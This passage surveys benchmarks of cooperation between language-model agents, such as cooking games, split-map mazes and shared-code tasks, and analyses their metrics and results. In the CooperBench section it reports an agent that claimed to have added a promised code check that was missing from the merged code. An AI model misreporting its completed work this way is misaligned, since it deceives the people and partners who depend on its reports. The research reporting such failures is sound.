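No model completed all four orders in any DuoCook game. In simpler kitchens, by contrast, nearly every agent succeeds, so the success rate can no longer distinguish between them. *Theory of Scene* (September 2026) therefore counts dishes per 50 steps in its open kitchen, where both cooks know the whole recipe.

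Both cooks ran the same language model, acted at the same time and couldn't talk. Identical agents tend to want the same chopping board. If two copies choose among *K* targets with the same probabilities *p*, the chance that they choose the same one is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{K}$$

With eight targets, they clash at least one time in eight. To take all eight in four steps, two per step, they must avoid a clash at every step, which has a probability of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.

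Predicting what the partner will do doesn't reliably help, because each copy may predict that the other will take the first board, and both then go to the second. The *Theory of Scene* method uses the one difference between the agents, a label such as "Chef" or "Assistant". Each agent works out from the shared scene how the team should divide the work, then takes the part that fits its label. The table compares this method with ReAct, a simple method in which each agent takes whatever action looks most useful.

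| Level | Dishes with ReAct | Dishes with *Theory of Scene* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.93 | 6.47 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 5.73 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 3.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 3.53 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.12 |

The average ratio is 1.67, compared with 1.49 for the best method that predicts the partner. Counting dishes separates the methods, but the average depends heavily on level 5, where ReAct delivered very little, and falls to 1.45 without that level. Hiding the partner's past actions lowered the average from 1.67 to 1.54, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A pair can therefore do well on this test with little or no attention to what the other cook has done.

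Time is another way to separate pairs that all succeed. ParaCook (2026) represents each cooking task as a graph of steps, with links showing which steps must wait for others. As *DuoCook* describes it, one language model sees the full starting state and plans for all the cooks, and the benchmark measures success and completion time. The time shows how well the plan overlaps work that can happen in parallel. In general, the shortest possible time *T* satisfies

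$$T \geq \max\left(L, \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

where *L* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, *W* is the total time for which the work keeps a cook busy, and *n* is the number of cooks.

Suppose a soup needs 10 steps of chopping, 20 of boiling and 2 of plating, and a salad needs 18 steps of work. One cook takes 50 steps if they finish the soup before starting the salad, but only 32 if they make the salad while the soup boils. A second cook can't improve on that, because the soup alone takes 32 steps. But if there are three salads instead of one, one cook needs at least 66 steps and two need at least 33.

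A fast time is evidence of good scheduling, but one cook can sometimes achieve it alone. Forced Coordination and Collab-Overcooked prevent this by placing some of what each cook needs out of that cook's reach, so both must take part to serve a soup.

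## Measuring teamwork as well as the finished dish

Even when both cooks must take part, a delivered dish doesn't show how well they worked together. A pair that spends half its moves fetching the wrong ingredients can still deliver the same dish as a pair that wastes none.

In Collab-Overcooked, Sun and colleagues therefore score the steps that led to the dish as well as the dish itself.

### A divided kitchen

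The two agents, Alice and Bob, share only a counter. Alice's side has the ingredients, the clean dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob's side has a pot, an oven and the place to serve. Both can see the whole kitchen, but only one gets the recipe, so they have to talk as well as pass things across the counter.

The agents talk in ordinary language, but an agent that wants help must also put the action it wants inside a "request" command. For example, Bob can send Alice one request to pick up an apple and then another to put it on the counter. If an agent tries something impossible, the software returns an error message and the agent tries again.

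Each of the six difficulty levels has five dishes. A dish's level depends on how many actions one agent has to perform for the other.

| Level | Example | Fewest actions, both agents | Fewest actions done for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiled egg | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | Baked potato slices | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Baked pumpkin soup | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | Zucchini and chickpea stew | 17 | 9 |
| 5 | Potato and pea patty | 27 | 12 or 14 |
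| 6 | Zucchini, green pea and onion patty | 34 | 17 or 19 |

Sun and colleagues give two different counts for the top two levels. The two agents must deliver the dish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time. When the limit was exactly the shortest time, GPT-4o failed most tasks.

### Scoring the sequence of actions

For each dish, Sun and colleagues wrote one or more reference sequences, which list the actions each agent would take in an efficient run. For baked pumpkin soup, Alice has seven actions: pick up a pumpkin, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the slices, put them on the counter, pick up a dish, and put the dish on the counter. Bob has nine, in which he puts the slices through the oven and the pot and then delivers the soup.

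The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) compares an agent's actions with its reference sequence:

$$\mathrm{TES} = \max_j \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D_j}{m_j + \beta^2 n}$$

Here *n* is the number of actions the agent took, *m*<sub>j</sub> is the length of reference *j*, and *D*<sub>j</sub> is how many of the reference's actions the agent completed in order, starting from the first. The constant β, set to 0.95, controls the penalty for extra actions. If a dish has several references, the agent is scored against the one that fits best. An agent that follows a reference exactly scores 1.

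In an example from Sun and colleagues, Alice should pick up tofu, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the pieces and put them on the counter. After cutting the tofu, however, Alice picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. The formula gives these scores after each action:

| Alice's action | Reference actions completed | TES | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up tofu | 1 of 5 | 0.32 | +0.32 |
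| Put it on the chopping board | 2 of 5 | 0.56 | +0.24 |
| Cut it | 3 of 5 | 0.74 | +0.18 |
| Pick up an egg | 3 of 5 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| Put the egg on the counter | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap between two sequences, would give this run 0.8. It counts the last action as a match because the command to put something on the counter doesn't name the object. TES gives no credit for that action because Alice skipped the step before it. If Alice then went back for the tofu and put it on the counter, the TES would rise to 0.84, short of 1 because of the two wasted actions.

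The last column is the Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES), the change in TES when an action *a* is added to the agent's earlier actions *h*. Progress Completeness (PC) is the average TES of all *K* agents at the end of the run:

$$\mathrm{ITES}(a, h) = \mathrm{TES}(h \cup a) - \mathrm{TES}(h), \qquad \mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{TES}(h_k)$$

If Alice ends on 0.6 and Bob on 0.4, PC is 0.5.

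Two more metrics separate asking for help from giving it. Initiating Capability (IC) is the share of the *N* necessary collaborations in which one agent made a useful request, and Responding Capability (RC) is the share in which the partner gave a useful response:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{ITES}(a_{\text{req}}^{(i)}, h) > 0\right], \qquad \mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{ITES}(a_{\text{resp}}^{(i)}, h) > 0\right]$$

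The bracket equals 1 if the action would raise the responding agent's TES and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob asks for the chopped tofu after Alice's third action. Complying would raise Alice's score from 0.74 to 0.88, so Bob's request counts as a success. Alice fetches the egg instead, which lowers her score to 0.66, so her response counts as a failure. The two metrics can therefore help identify which partner went wrong, which isn't clear from a failed dish alone.

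### Results by difficulty

Sun and colleagues published their final study, which covers 13 models, in November 2025. An earlier version gives the following success rates in percent, with PC in brackets. Each model attempted every dish ten times, for 50 runs per level.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 (86) | 86 (85) | 68 (77) | 34 (44) | 2 (29) | 4 (22) |
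| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 (78) | 76 (72) | 56 (67) | 22 (50) | 4 (30) | 6 (33) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 (77) | 64 (68) | 14 (47) | 8 (31) | 0 (23) | 0 (18) |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70 (75) | 42 (63) | 22 (55) | 6 (45) | 0 (30) | 0 (18) |
| o1-mini | 70 (74) | 2 (36) | 0 (34) | 0 (25) | 0 (20) | 0 (13) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 (73) | 44 (62) | 14 (40) | 4 (34) | 2 (22) | 0 (19) |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 (68) | 8 (43) | 0 (36) | 0 (25) | 0 (15) | 0 (12) |
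| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 (50) | 4 (27) | 0 (24) | 0 (19) | 0 (14) | 0 (14) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 (45) | 0 (13) | 0 (9) | 0 (8) | 0 (6) | 0 (5) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4 (33) | 0 (15) | 0 (12) | 0 (11) | 0 (9) | 0 (7) |

Success was rare for every model at levels 5 and 6, but PC still separates pairs that got about a third of the way from pairs that barely started. PC can also change the ranking, as it did at level 4, where GPT-4o delivered 17 dishes and DeepSeek-V3 delivered 11, but DeepSeek-V3 had the higher PC. The difference in deliveries is small enough to be chance, so it's unclear which model was the better teammate.

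DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best overall in the same version of the study, but it used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, and its performance fell sharply on the harder dishes. Five pairs of people, who had ten seconds at each time step to think and talk, did well at every level. Each pair cooked 12 dishes, so practice may have helped them with the harder ones.

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters had a higher RC than IC, so they were better at answering requests than at making them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' training in following instructions. If that's right, a high RC is weak evidence of teamwork, because Alice can earn it by carrying out exact commands. Both scores fell as the dishes became harder. The same collaborative action was more likely to fail late in a recipe than early.

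Sun and colleagues conclude that the models interpret goals well but are weak at active collaboration and continuous adaptation. The gap between IC and RC and the decline over longer recipes support the finding of weakness. The evidence that the models interpret goals well is less direct, because none of the five metrics isolates that ability.

Sun and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring the models' attention, meaning how strongly they drew on each part of their prompts. An agent had usually attended more to the rules for collaborating when it made a useful request, and had often concentrated too much on the recipe when it failed. The researchers then shifted the attention of two Qwen models toward the successful pattern. This improved results by 35% to 64% in cases that had gone wrong and had little effect on the others. It is good evidence that the prompt already contained the instructions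 needed for better teamwork but the models used them poorly, though it comes from only two models of one family, on dishes at levels 1 and 5.

Results also depend on how the prompt explains collaboration. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, used the same kitchen to test models of different sizes, both with copies of themselves and with other models. Larger models collaborated better when the instructions clearly explained how to collaborate. Without that explanation, the models struggled, and larger ones were not reliably better. A low IC may therefore partly reflect the scaffold.

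The ten models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their poor results at levels 4 to 6 are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But greater capability may not make models better partners. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 study, tested eight models in a much simpler game in which agents lose nothing by helping and the instructions tell them all to help. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative, and OpenAI's o3 did poorly. Since the game gives agents no strategic reason to withhold help, complicated recipes can't be the only obstacle to cooperation.

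### When cooperation is optional

In a divided kitchen, the agents have to cooperate to deliver anything, so the benchmark can't test whether they know when cooperation is worthwhile. *Beyond Task Success*, another 2026 study, adds layouts to Collab-Overcooked in which either agent could finish the dish alone, so the only reason to work together is to save effort or time.

Suppose one cook needs 40 steps and 40 actions to make a soup. A pair makes it in 30 steps but uses 56 actions, because the cooks also pass things back and forth and sometimes fetch the same ingredient. Saving 10 steps with 16 extra actions is a good trade in a restaurant with customers waiting, but a poor one if every action costs money. If the pair had also taken 40 steps, the second cook would have added actions without saving any time.

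*Beyond Task Success* treats each run as one outcome of a finite-horizon cooperative Markov game. In its standard form, such a game has a state *s* (here, the positions of the cooks and food), and each agent chooses an action *a* at every step:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, a_t^2), \qquad R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t^1, a_t^2)$$

"Markov" means the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the two agents' actions. "Finite-horizon" means the game ends after at most *T* steps, and "cooperative" means both agents receive the same reward *R*. A shared reward can't show which agent did the work or how much effort the pair wasted.

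The study therefore also measures four aspects of how the pair worked. This invented run in an optional layout illustrates them. Bob asks for onions at step 4 and gets them at step 9. He asks for a dish at step 12, but Alice is chopping carrots that nobody needs, so he fetches it himself at step 18.

| What the study measures | What happened in the invented run |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Alice chops carrots that the soup doesn't use |
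| Timely response | Alice answers the first request after five steps and never answers the second |
| Useful signals | The request for onions leads to a handoff, while the request for a dish leads to nothing |
| Robustness to the partner | One run can't show this, so Bob has to cook with other models as well |

For the third measure, the study checks each message against the events logged after it. For the fourth, it tries models from three families in both roles, since a model that does well in Bob's role with a certain partner may do badly in Alice's. Three models give nine pairings, including each model with a copy of itself.

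High success often came with redundant actions and with requests that the partner answered late or not at all. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role. The study also counts corrections by the software that checks the agents' actions against the agents. In the original benchmark, an agent can try again after an impossible action, so some of the successful pairs there may have needed a lot of help. Asking the agents to reason about their partner's thoughts improved some of the metrics but didn't reliably prevent these failures.

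### How a good team can score badly

Process metrics need a standard of good teamwork, and the standard may be too narrow. For baked pumpkin soup, Sun and colleagues list only one reference sequence, in which Alice prepares the pumpkin before fetching the dish. If Alice fetched the dish first and then did everything else in the listed order, while Bob followed the reference exactly, the pair would use the same 16 actions and could still deliver the soup within the time limit. But TES would count only Alice's five pumpkin actions as matches, so she would score 5/7, or 0.71, and PC would be 0.86. If Bob requested the dish first, his request would count as failed, even though the soup needs a dish.

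A small penalty may be fair because the pumpkin reaches the oven later. But the penalty's size doesn't depend on how much time the pair lost. Sun and colleagues allow several references where the order doesn't affect efficiency, such as when preparing two ingredients. They also acknowledge that nobody could list every good sequence in a more complex environment, which would bias the scores toward the listed ones.

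A metric could instead check only the steps whose order matters. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* points out that some steps have to come before others, such as chopping before plating, whichever plan the cooks choose. A score based on these constraints and the total time would allow any workable plan, but it would still need a rule for wasted actions.

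IC also gives no credit for help that no one requested. If Alice notices that Bob will soon need a dish and brings him one unasked, the handoff can raise PC but not IC. An experienced pair of cooks who rarely needed to ask each other for help would have a low IC. Sun and colleagues defend IC and RC partly by pointing out that earlier research used similar measures, but that doesn't show that the scores match good teamwork. Their case would be more convincing if members of pairs with high scores on easy dishes also did better with new partners on harder ones.

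Simple counts are easier to inflate. A pair can pass an onion back and forth without getting any closer to a soup, or send more messages, which is why the message counts in AgentWorld need careful interpretation. Extra messages don't raise the score in Collab-Overcooked, because a request counts only if it would advance the sequence. But TES covers only actions, so a pair that needs 20 messages for a handoff can score as well as a pair that needs one. *Beyond Task Success* checks what each message led to, so it can count the other 19 against the pair. Its measure of timely response also needs careful interpretation, since Alice might be right to finish an urgent job before answering Bob, or to ignore a bad request.

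Points for intermediate steps can also reward activity that doesn't help finish a dish. In the kitchen that Biswas and colleagues use, both agents receive 0.5 points whenever either one interacts with an object and 10 points for a finished dish, so twenty pointless interactions are worth as much as a dish. Xu and colleagues are more selective. They give 2 points for each onion added to a pot, 2 for picking up a dish once a pot contains onions, 2 for plating the soup and 10 for delivering it. A pair that plates a soup but never serves it still earns 10 of the 20 possible points.

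*CollabBench* (2026) uses a model judge instead of reference sequences. The judge reads an agent's actions and reasoning three steps at a time, looks for conflicts, such as an action that contradicts the agent's own plan, and rates how serious they are from 1 to 5. An agent can therefore score well with an unusual plan, or even a bad one, if it carries the plan out consistently.

The judge's instructions also include the opinion that a cook should avoid picking up a dish before the soup is ready, whereas Xu and colleagues give 2 points for picking one up early. Either rule can be right, because a cook who waits by the pot with a dish can serve the soup as soon as it is done but can't carry onions to a second pot in the meantime.

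## Pairs and teams in mazes, shared code and open worlds

Researchers can also judge a pair without defining good teamwork, by comparing its result with what one agent achieves alone. The pair's shortfall is the collaboration gap:

$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

Here *s*<sub>solo</sub> is the score of one agent with all the information, and *s*<sub>pair</sub> is the score of two agents with that information split between them. Suppose one agent with a full map solves 90 of 100 mazes, while two copies of it, each with half the map, together solve 60. The gap is 30 points. If one agent given both half-maps solves 85, merging the halves accounts for 5 points of the gap and splitting the job between two agents accounts for the other 25.

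The comparison is fair only if the solo agent and the pair have the same information. If the solo agent had only one half-map, it might solve 10 mazes, and the pair would look six times as good only because it had the whole map.

There is also no single way to give a pair and a single agent equal budgets. If every agent may take 60 steps, the pair gets 120 and can win by doing more work. Researchers can give each member 30 steps instead, but then the pair finishes in half the time, and it may cost more to run because its agents also write messages.

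### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured the gap in 32 models, using mazes of 36 cells. Each agent gets a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show everything. The agents move one step at a time and must agree on every step, but they can talk in any way they like. Another language model then extracts the agreed route, and a program checks it against the real maze. The score is

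$$\frac{a - b}{a}$$

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone when they had the full map. About a third of the models did significantly worse when they had to merge two half-maps, and almost all did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves.

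In one example, one copy of Grok 3 described cells by row and then column, while another read the numbers as column and then row. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. They then "agreed" that an open cell was a wall.

Davidson and colleagues also mixed models. In this table, the model in the left-hand column sends the first message:

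| First to speak | with o3 | with GPT-4.1 | with GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. In the conversations that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 opened by defining its coordinates, listing every cell on its map and asking about the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 mini opened by describing only the cells next to the start. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time. The order made no difference to o3 and GPT-4.1, however, so a strong opening doesn't always matter.

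This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which o3 starts the conversation and a copy of the weaker model replaces it after a few turns. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models they tried. o3 had seen only half the map at that point, so it couldn't have revealed the route. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had already talked.

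All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the relay test used only one strong model. The test is good evidence that the weak models could follow a clear system once someone had set it up, but it doesn't show that they needed a stronger model, since written instructions might have the same effect.

### Where the information gets lost

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested such instructions. They also extended the comparison to 32 tasks and 11 models from seven providers. The spatial tasks are mostly mazes and routes. Relational tasks ask about networks such as family trees, and constraint puzzles include seating plans and meeting schedules. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

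| Setting | Spatial | Relational | Constraint puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, full information | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, one half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

A single agent that had to merge the halves lost at most 0.05. Between 80% and 86% of the gap appeared only when two agents had to merge them together, so difficulty with the puzzles can't explain most of it. All 11 models lost the largest share of their solo score on spatial tasks and the smallest on constraint puzzles. Weaker models lost more than stronger ones.

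For the strongest models, the gap between a solo agent and a pair depends on the solo agent's budget. A pair has many turns in which to notice a mistake, so Sun, Wang and colleagues let the solo agent review its answer once. The review barely changed GPT-5's score, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.899 to 0.945. Two copies of Sonnet averaged 0.869, so the gap for Sonnet is 0.076 with the review and 0.030 without it.

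On the constraint puzzles, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. Real models fall short of an ideal agent, which could never do worse than a pair if it had all the information, because it could simulate both sides of the conversation.

To find out where conversations go wrong, Sun, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failures and grouped the descriptions into four stages:

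| Stage | What the pair should do | What happened in one failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | base every claim on something that one of them can see | an agent swapped rows and columns in its own list of walls, and the false walls shaped the final route |
| Querying | ask the partner for missing facts | two agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right |
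| Integration | write out the combined information before deciding | two agents agreed on the first step through a maze, and one of them then ended the conversation |
| Re-derivation | have the partner work through the answer again | an agent's route crossed a cell that its own combined map marked as a wall, and it finished before its partner could check |

At least two of these steps were missing in 67% of the failed runs. Another 13% failed with none of the steps missing, so the list doesn't cover every cause of failure.

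The researchers then added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompt. For example, an agent had to give the source of every number, and neither agent could finish until the other had reworked the answer. The four instructions together closed about 38% of the gap (confidence interval 24% to 52%). Removing the instruction to rework the answer reduced this to 10%. Removing the instruction to write out the combined information only reduced it to 36%, although that habit had been the best single predictor of the size of the gap in ordinary conversations. So a habit that good pairs share may add little when a prompt imposes it on others. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, since the main analysis gives an average gain of 0.079 and a separate analysis of 31 tasks gives 0.037.

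Sun, Wang and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano with three much stronger models. Nano scores 0.352 with a copy of itself, but the mixed pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, closer to the stronger model's score with its own copy than to nano's. GPT-5 and nano did slightly better when nano spoke first (0.756 against 0.706), the opposite of what happened with o3 in the mazes. The advantage of having the stronger model lead may depend on the task or the models.

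### Two programmers on one project

Unlike agents in a maze, who can't finish without talking, programmers can each write their own part without talking and discover later that the parts don't fit. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks where this can happen, built from 12 open-source software libraries. In one, the first agent has to make images editable and the second has to add backups, and both features change the code that saves an image.

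The agents work on separate copies of the project and can send each other messages at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent. The best models failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. Khatua and colleagues argue that coding difficulty alone can't explain these failures. It may still explain some of them, because an agent that solved a problem once may fail the next time. If each agent had an 80% chance of repeating its success, both would do so only 64% of the time.

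Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. Even if each figure came from only ten tasks, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Two workers can therefore split the tasks, though the result doesn't show which skill helped the human pairs do better.

Khatua and colleagues describe three ways in which the agents failed. First, their messages were often vague, late or wrong. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but in the January version of the study, turning messages off made no significant difference to success. Messages did reduce conflicts between the two sets of changes. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But one pair that agreed exactly which lines each would edit still produced a merged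 program that failed, because they never discussed the values their code should use.

The second is broken commitments and false expectations. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. In another exchange, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs, the most common cause of failure (42%) was an agent ignoring what it had been told about its partner's work. Broken promises caused 32% of the failures and poor communication 26%.

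The third is trouble with version control, the software that programmers use to share and combine their changes. CooperBench's documentation describes an optional setting in which agents can send code to a shared repository, fetch their partner's version and merge the two. An agent could then check whether its partner had kept a promise by reading the code, but the agents had difficulty using these tools to coordinate while they worked.

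In a small test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that drop may have occurred because more features had to succeed. If each new agent brought another feature, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates are lower, which is consistent with agents interfering with each other, since the number of pairs that can interfere rises from one to three to six.

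### Teams in open worlds

Alem is a survival game that lasts longer than the maze and coding tasks, and a team has to explore, craft tools, trade and fight. Its rules resemble those of Craftax, an earlier game for testing AI agents. Software generates a new world each time, so agents can't rely on a remembered map. In *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with each team consisting of copies of one model. On average, the teams earned about 6% of the maximum reward.

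Alem scores coordination separately from the basic tasks because the game is also hard for one player, so a low total alone doesn't reveal a coordination problem. GPT-5.4 did well on the basic tasks and much worse on coordination. With no practice in the game, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available reward on the hard coordination setting, compared with 17.6% for agents that had trained in the game for a billion steps. A revised version of the paper, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), identifies communication as the largest contributor to coordination.

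In *AgentWorld* (September 2026), 3 to 20 agents with different skills work toward a shared goal. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent takes one action per round, and sending a message uses up that action. The benchmark also traces each success back to the actions that contributed to it.

| Model | Tasks completed | Messages per task | Useful actions, all tasks | Useful actions, successful tasks |
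|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 11.0 | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 26.6 | 29% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 44.1 | 21% | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 7.5 | 13% | about 63% |

GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages but came third. DeepSeek sent the fewest and came last, and it usually didn't send its first message until the fifth round. Four models are too few to show how much communication works best, and doing badly may itself lead a team to send more messages.

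In successful runs in *AgentWorld*, more than half of each model's actions were useful. The paper's conclusion that less than a third of all actions contribute to success, even for the best model, is misleading because its metric gives every failed task a score of zero, whatever the agents did. The models differ much more in how often they succeed than in the share of actions they waste when they succeed. (The table's last figure for DeepSeek is its overall score divided by its success rate.)

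Gemini 3 Flash was also tested under other conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Team, with one agent that reads every message and coordinates | 60.0% |
| Normal team | 52.0% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| Team without messages, but with a plan written by people | 17.6% |

The team did far better when its agents could communicate. It also beat the single agent, but a team of ten takes ten actions in each round and the single agent takes one, so the team's lead could come from the extra actions alone rather than from teamwork. The normal team's 52.0% comes from all 100 tasks, while the percentages for the other conditions appear to come from about 35, the size of the subset used in *AgentWorld*'s other tests. This makes little difference, because the normal team completed 54.3% of that subset.

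Most of the models in the main runs are small, inexpensive versions, so the results are weak evidence of how teams of the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### When a second agent helps

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls for the total number of steps, and most of the models tested still did better with a partner. The agents move around a simulated home, see it through images, and collect or put away objects. In the "parallel" version of each task, every agent can enter every room. One agent gets 60 steps, and two agents get 30 each.

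Since the total number of steps is the same, the pair must have done better by using its steps more efficiently, not by working in parallel. One likely reason is that two agents can start in different rooms. Suppose the work in the bedroom takes 24 steps, the work in the kitchen takes 24, and the walk between them takes 12. One agent needs 60 steps, but a pair with an agent in each room needs 48. Two agents can also see two rooms at once, so the comparison controls for the number of steps but not for what the agents can observe.

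Liu and colleagues increased the team from one agent to five while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Performance rose at first, but further agents helped less and eventually lowered it. The InternVL3.5 models performed well alone but did worse with even one partner.

In the "sequential" version, each agent can enter only some of the rooms and has to hand objects over, much as the cooks do in Collab-Overcooked. Success rates were generally lower than in the parallel version, and turning off messages hurt performance more. In both versions, success rates were 12 to 13 points higher when agents asked a partner to do something specific, such as pick up a particular object. In the sequential version, they were 11.5 points lower when agents divided up rooms or broad subtasks. These differences may not be causal, because agents may divide tasks differently when the tasks are hard.

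The benchmarks differ in ways that help explain their opposite results:

| Benchmark | How the agents' work is connected | Team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| *The Collaboration Gap* | both must agree on every step | almost always worse |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | each holds half of the information needed | usually worse |
| *CooperBench* | separate features that change the same code | worse |
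| *MECoBench*, parallel | mostly separate objects and rooms | usually better with two agents |
| *AgentWorld* | separate jobs that supply one another | better, but with more actions |

A second agent seems to help most when the work divides into parts that don't affect each other. An agent that fetches the wrong cup in *MECoBench* wastes a few steps, but its partner can still finish the other half of the job. In a maze, one misunderstood coordinate can ruin every later step, and in *CooperBench* one bad assumption makes both features fail. The gap in *The Collaboration Tax* also fits this pattern, since it was largest on routes and smallest on puzzles where part of the answer can be right even if the rest is wrong.

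How well one agent does alone also affects what a benchmark can show about teamwork. Sun, Wang and colleagues chose tasks that a single agent finds easy, so that any loss would come from coordination. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone, so a partner could raise the score by at most 0.006 but could lower it by much more. In *MECoBench*, weak and middling models had more room to improve, and they gained the most. A benchmark of easy tasks can therefore measure how much teamwork lowers performance, but it can't show how much a team would help on tasks too hard for one agent.

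These explanations come from comparing benchmarks that also differ in their models, tools and rules. *MECoBench* has two versions of each task, but the sequential version allows 80 steps in total and has no single-agent result for comparison. *CooperBench* could provide a cleaner test because the reference solutions for the two features don't conflict in about 23% of its tasks. If overlapping work causes most of the gap, the gap should be much smaller on those tasks than on the rest, with the same models and limits.

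## Teams of agents doing machine-learning research

On CooperBench, two agents had to fit their code into one program, so a mistake by either could spoil the work of both. In machine-learning research, several agents can often each train a model, have the same verifier score all the models, and keep the best. They depend on each other only if someone divides the work between them or they build on each other's results.

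### Delegating, searching in parallel and sharing

An agent that delegates to subagents, as in the shadow evaluations, must split the project into parts, explain each part, and check and combine the results. Agents that search in parallel without communicating don't need to coordinate, because the verifier picks the winner at the end. Agents that share findings or models as they work have no manager, so each must decide which results to trust and which ideas to try that the others aren't already trying.

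Agents that share notes can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes and results while working on a software library. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. The notes showed what an agent had finished, but not reliably what it was about to start. One agent had announced its plan for the second feature, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out.

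*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organizing agents on 12 tasks with a verifier, some of them in machine learning. Every agent ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours. Ten separate teams of ten agents, each team with its own forum, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that size.

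A simple formula explains most of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of *N* attempts is

$$V = \mu + \sigma a_N$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one attempt, and *a*<sub>N</sub> is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100). On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives

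$$52.1 + 2.51 \times 11.8 \approx 81.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 79.0 + 1.54 \times 8.5 \approx 92.1$$

for 100 agents and for ten teams. Sharing raises the average, and having several teams gives several chances of an unusually good result. A team of 100 gets only one chance. The formula predicts a 13% advantage for the ten teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17%. On three of the 12 tasks it picks the wrong winner, because the real scores are often far from normal.

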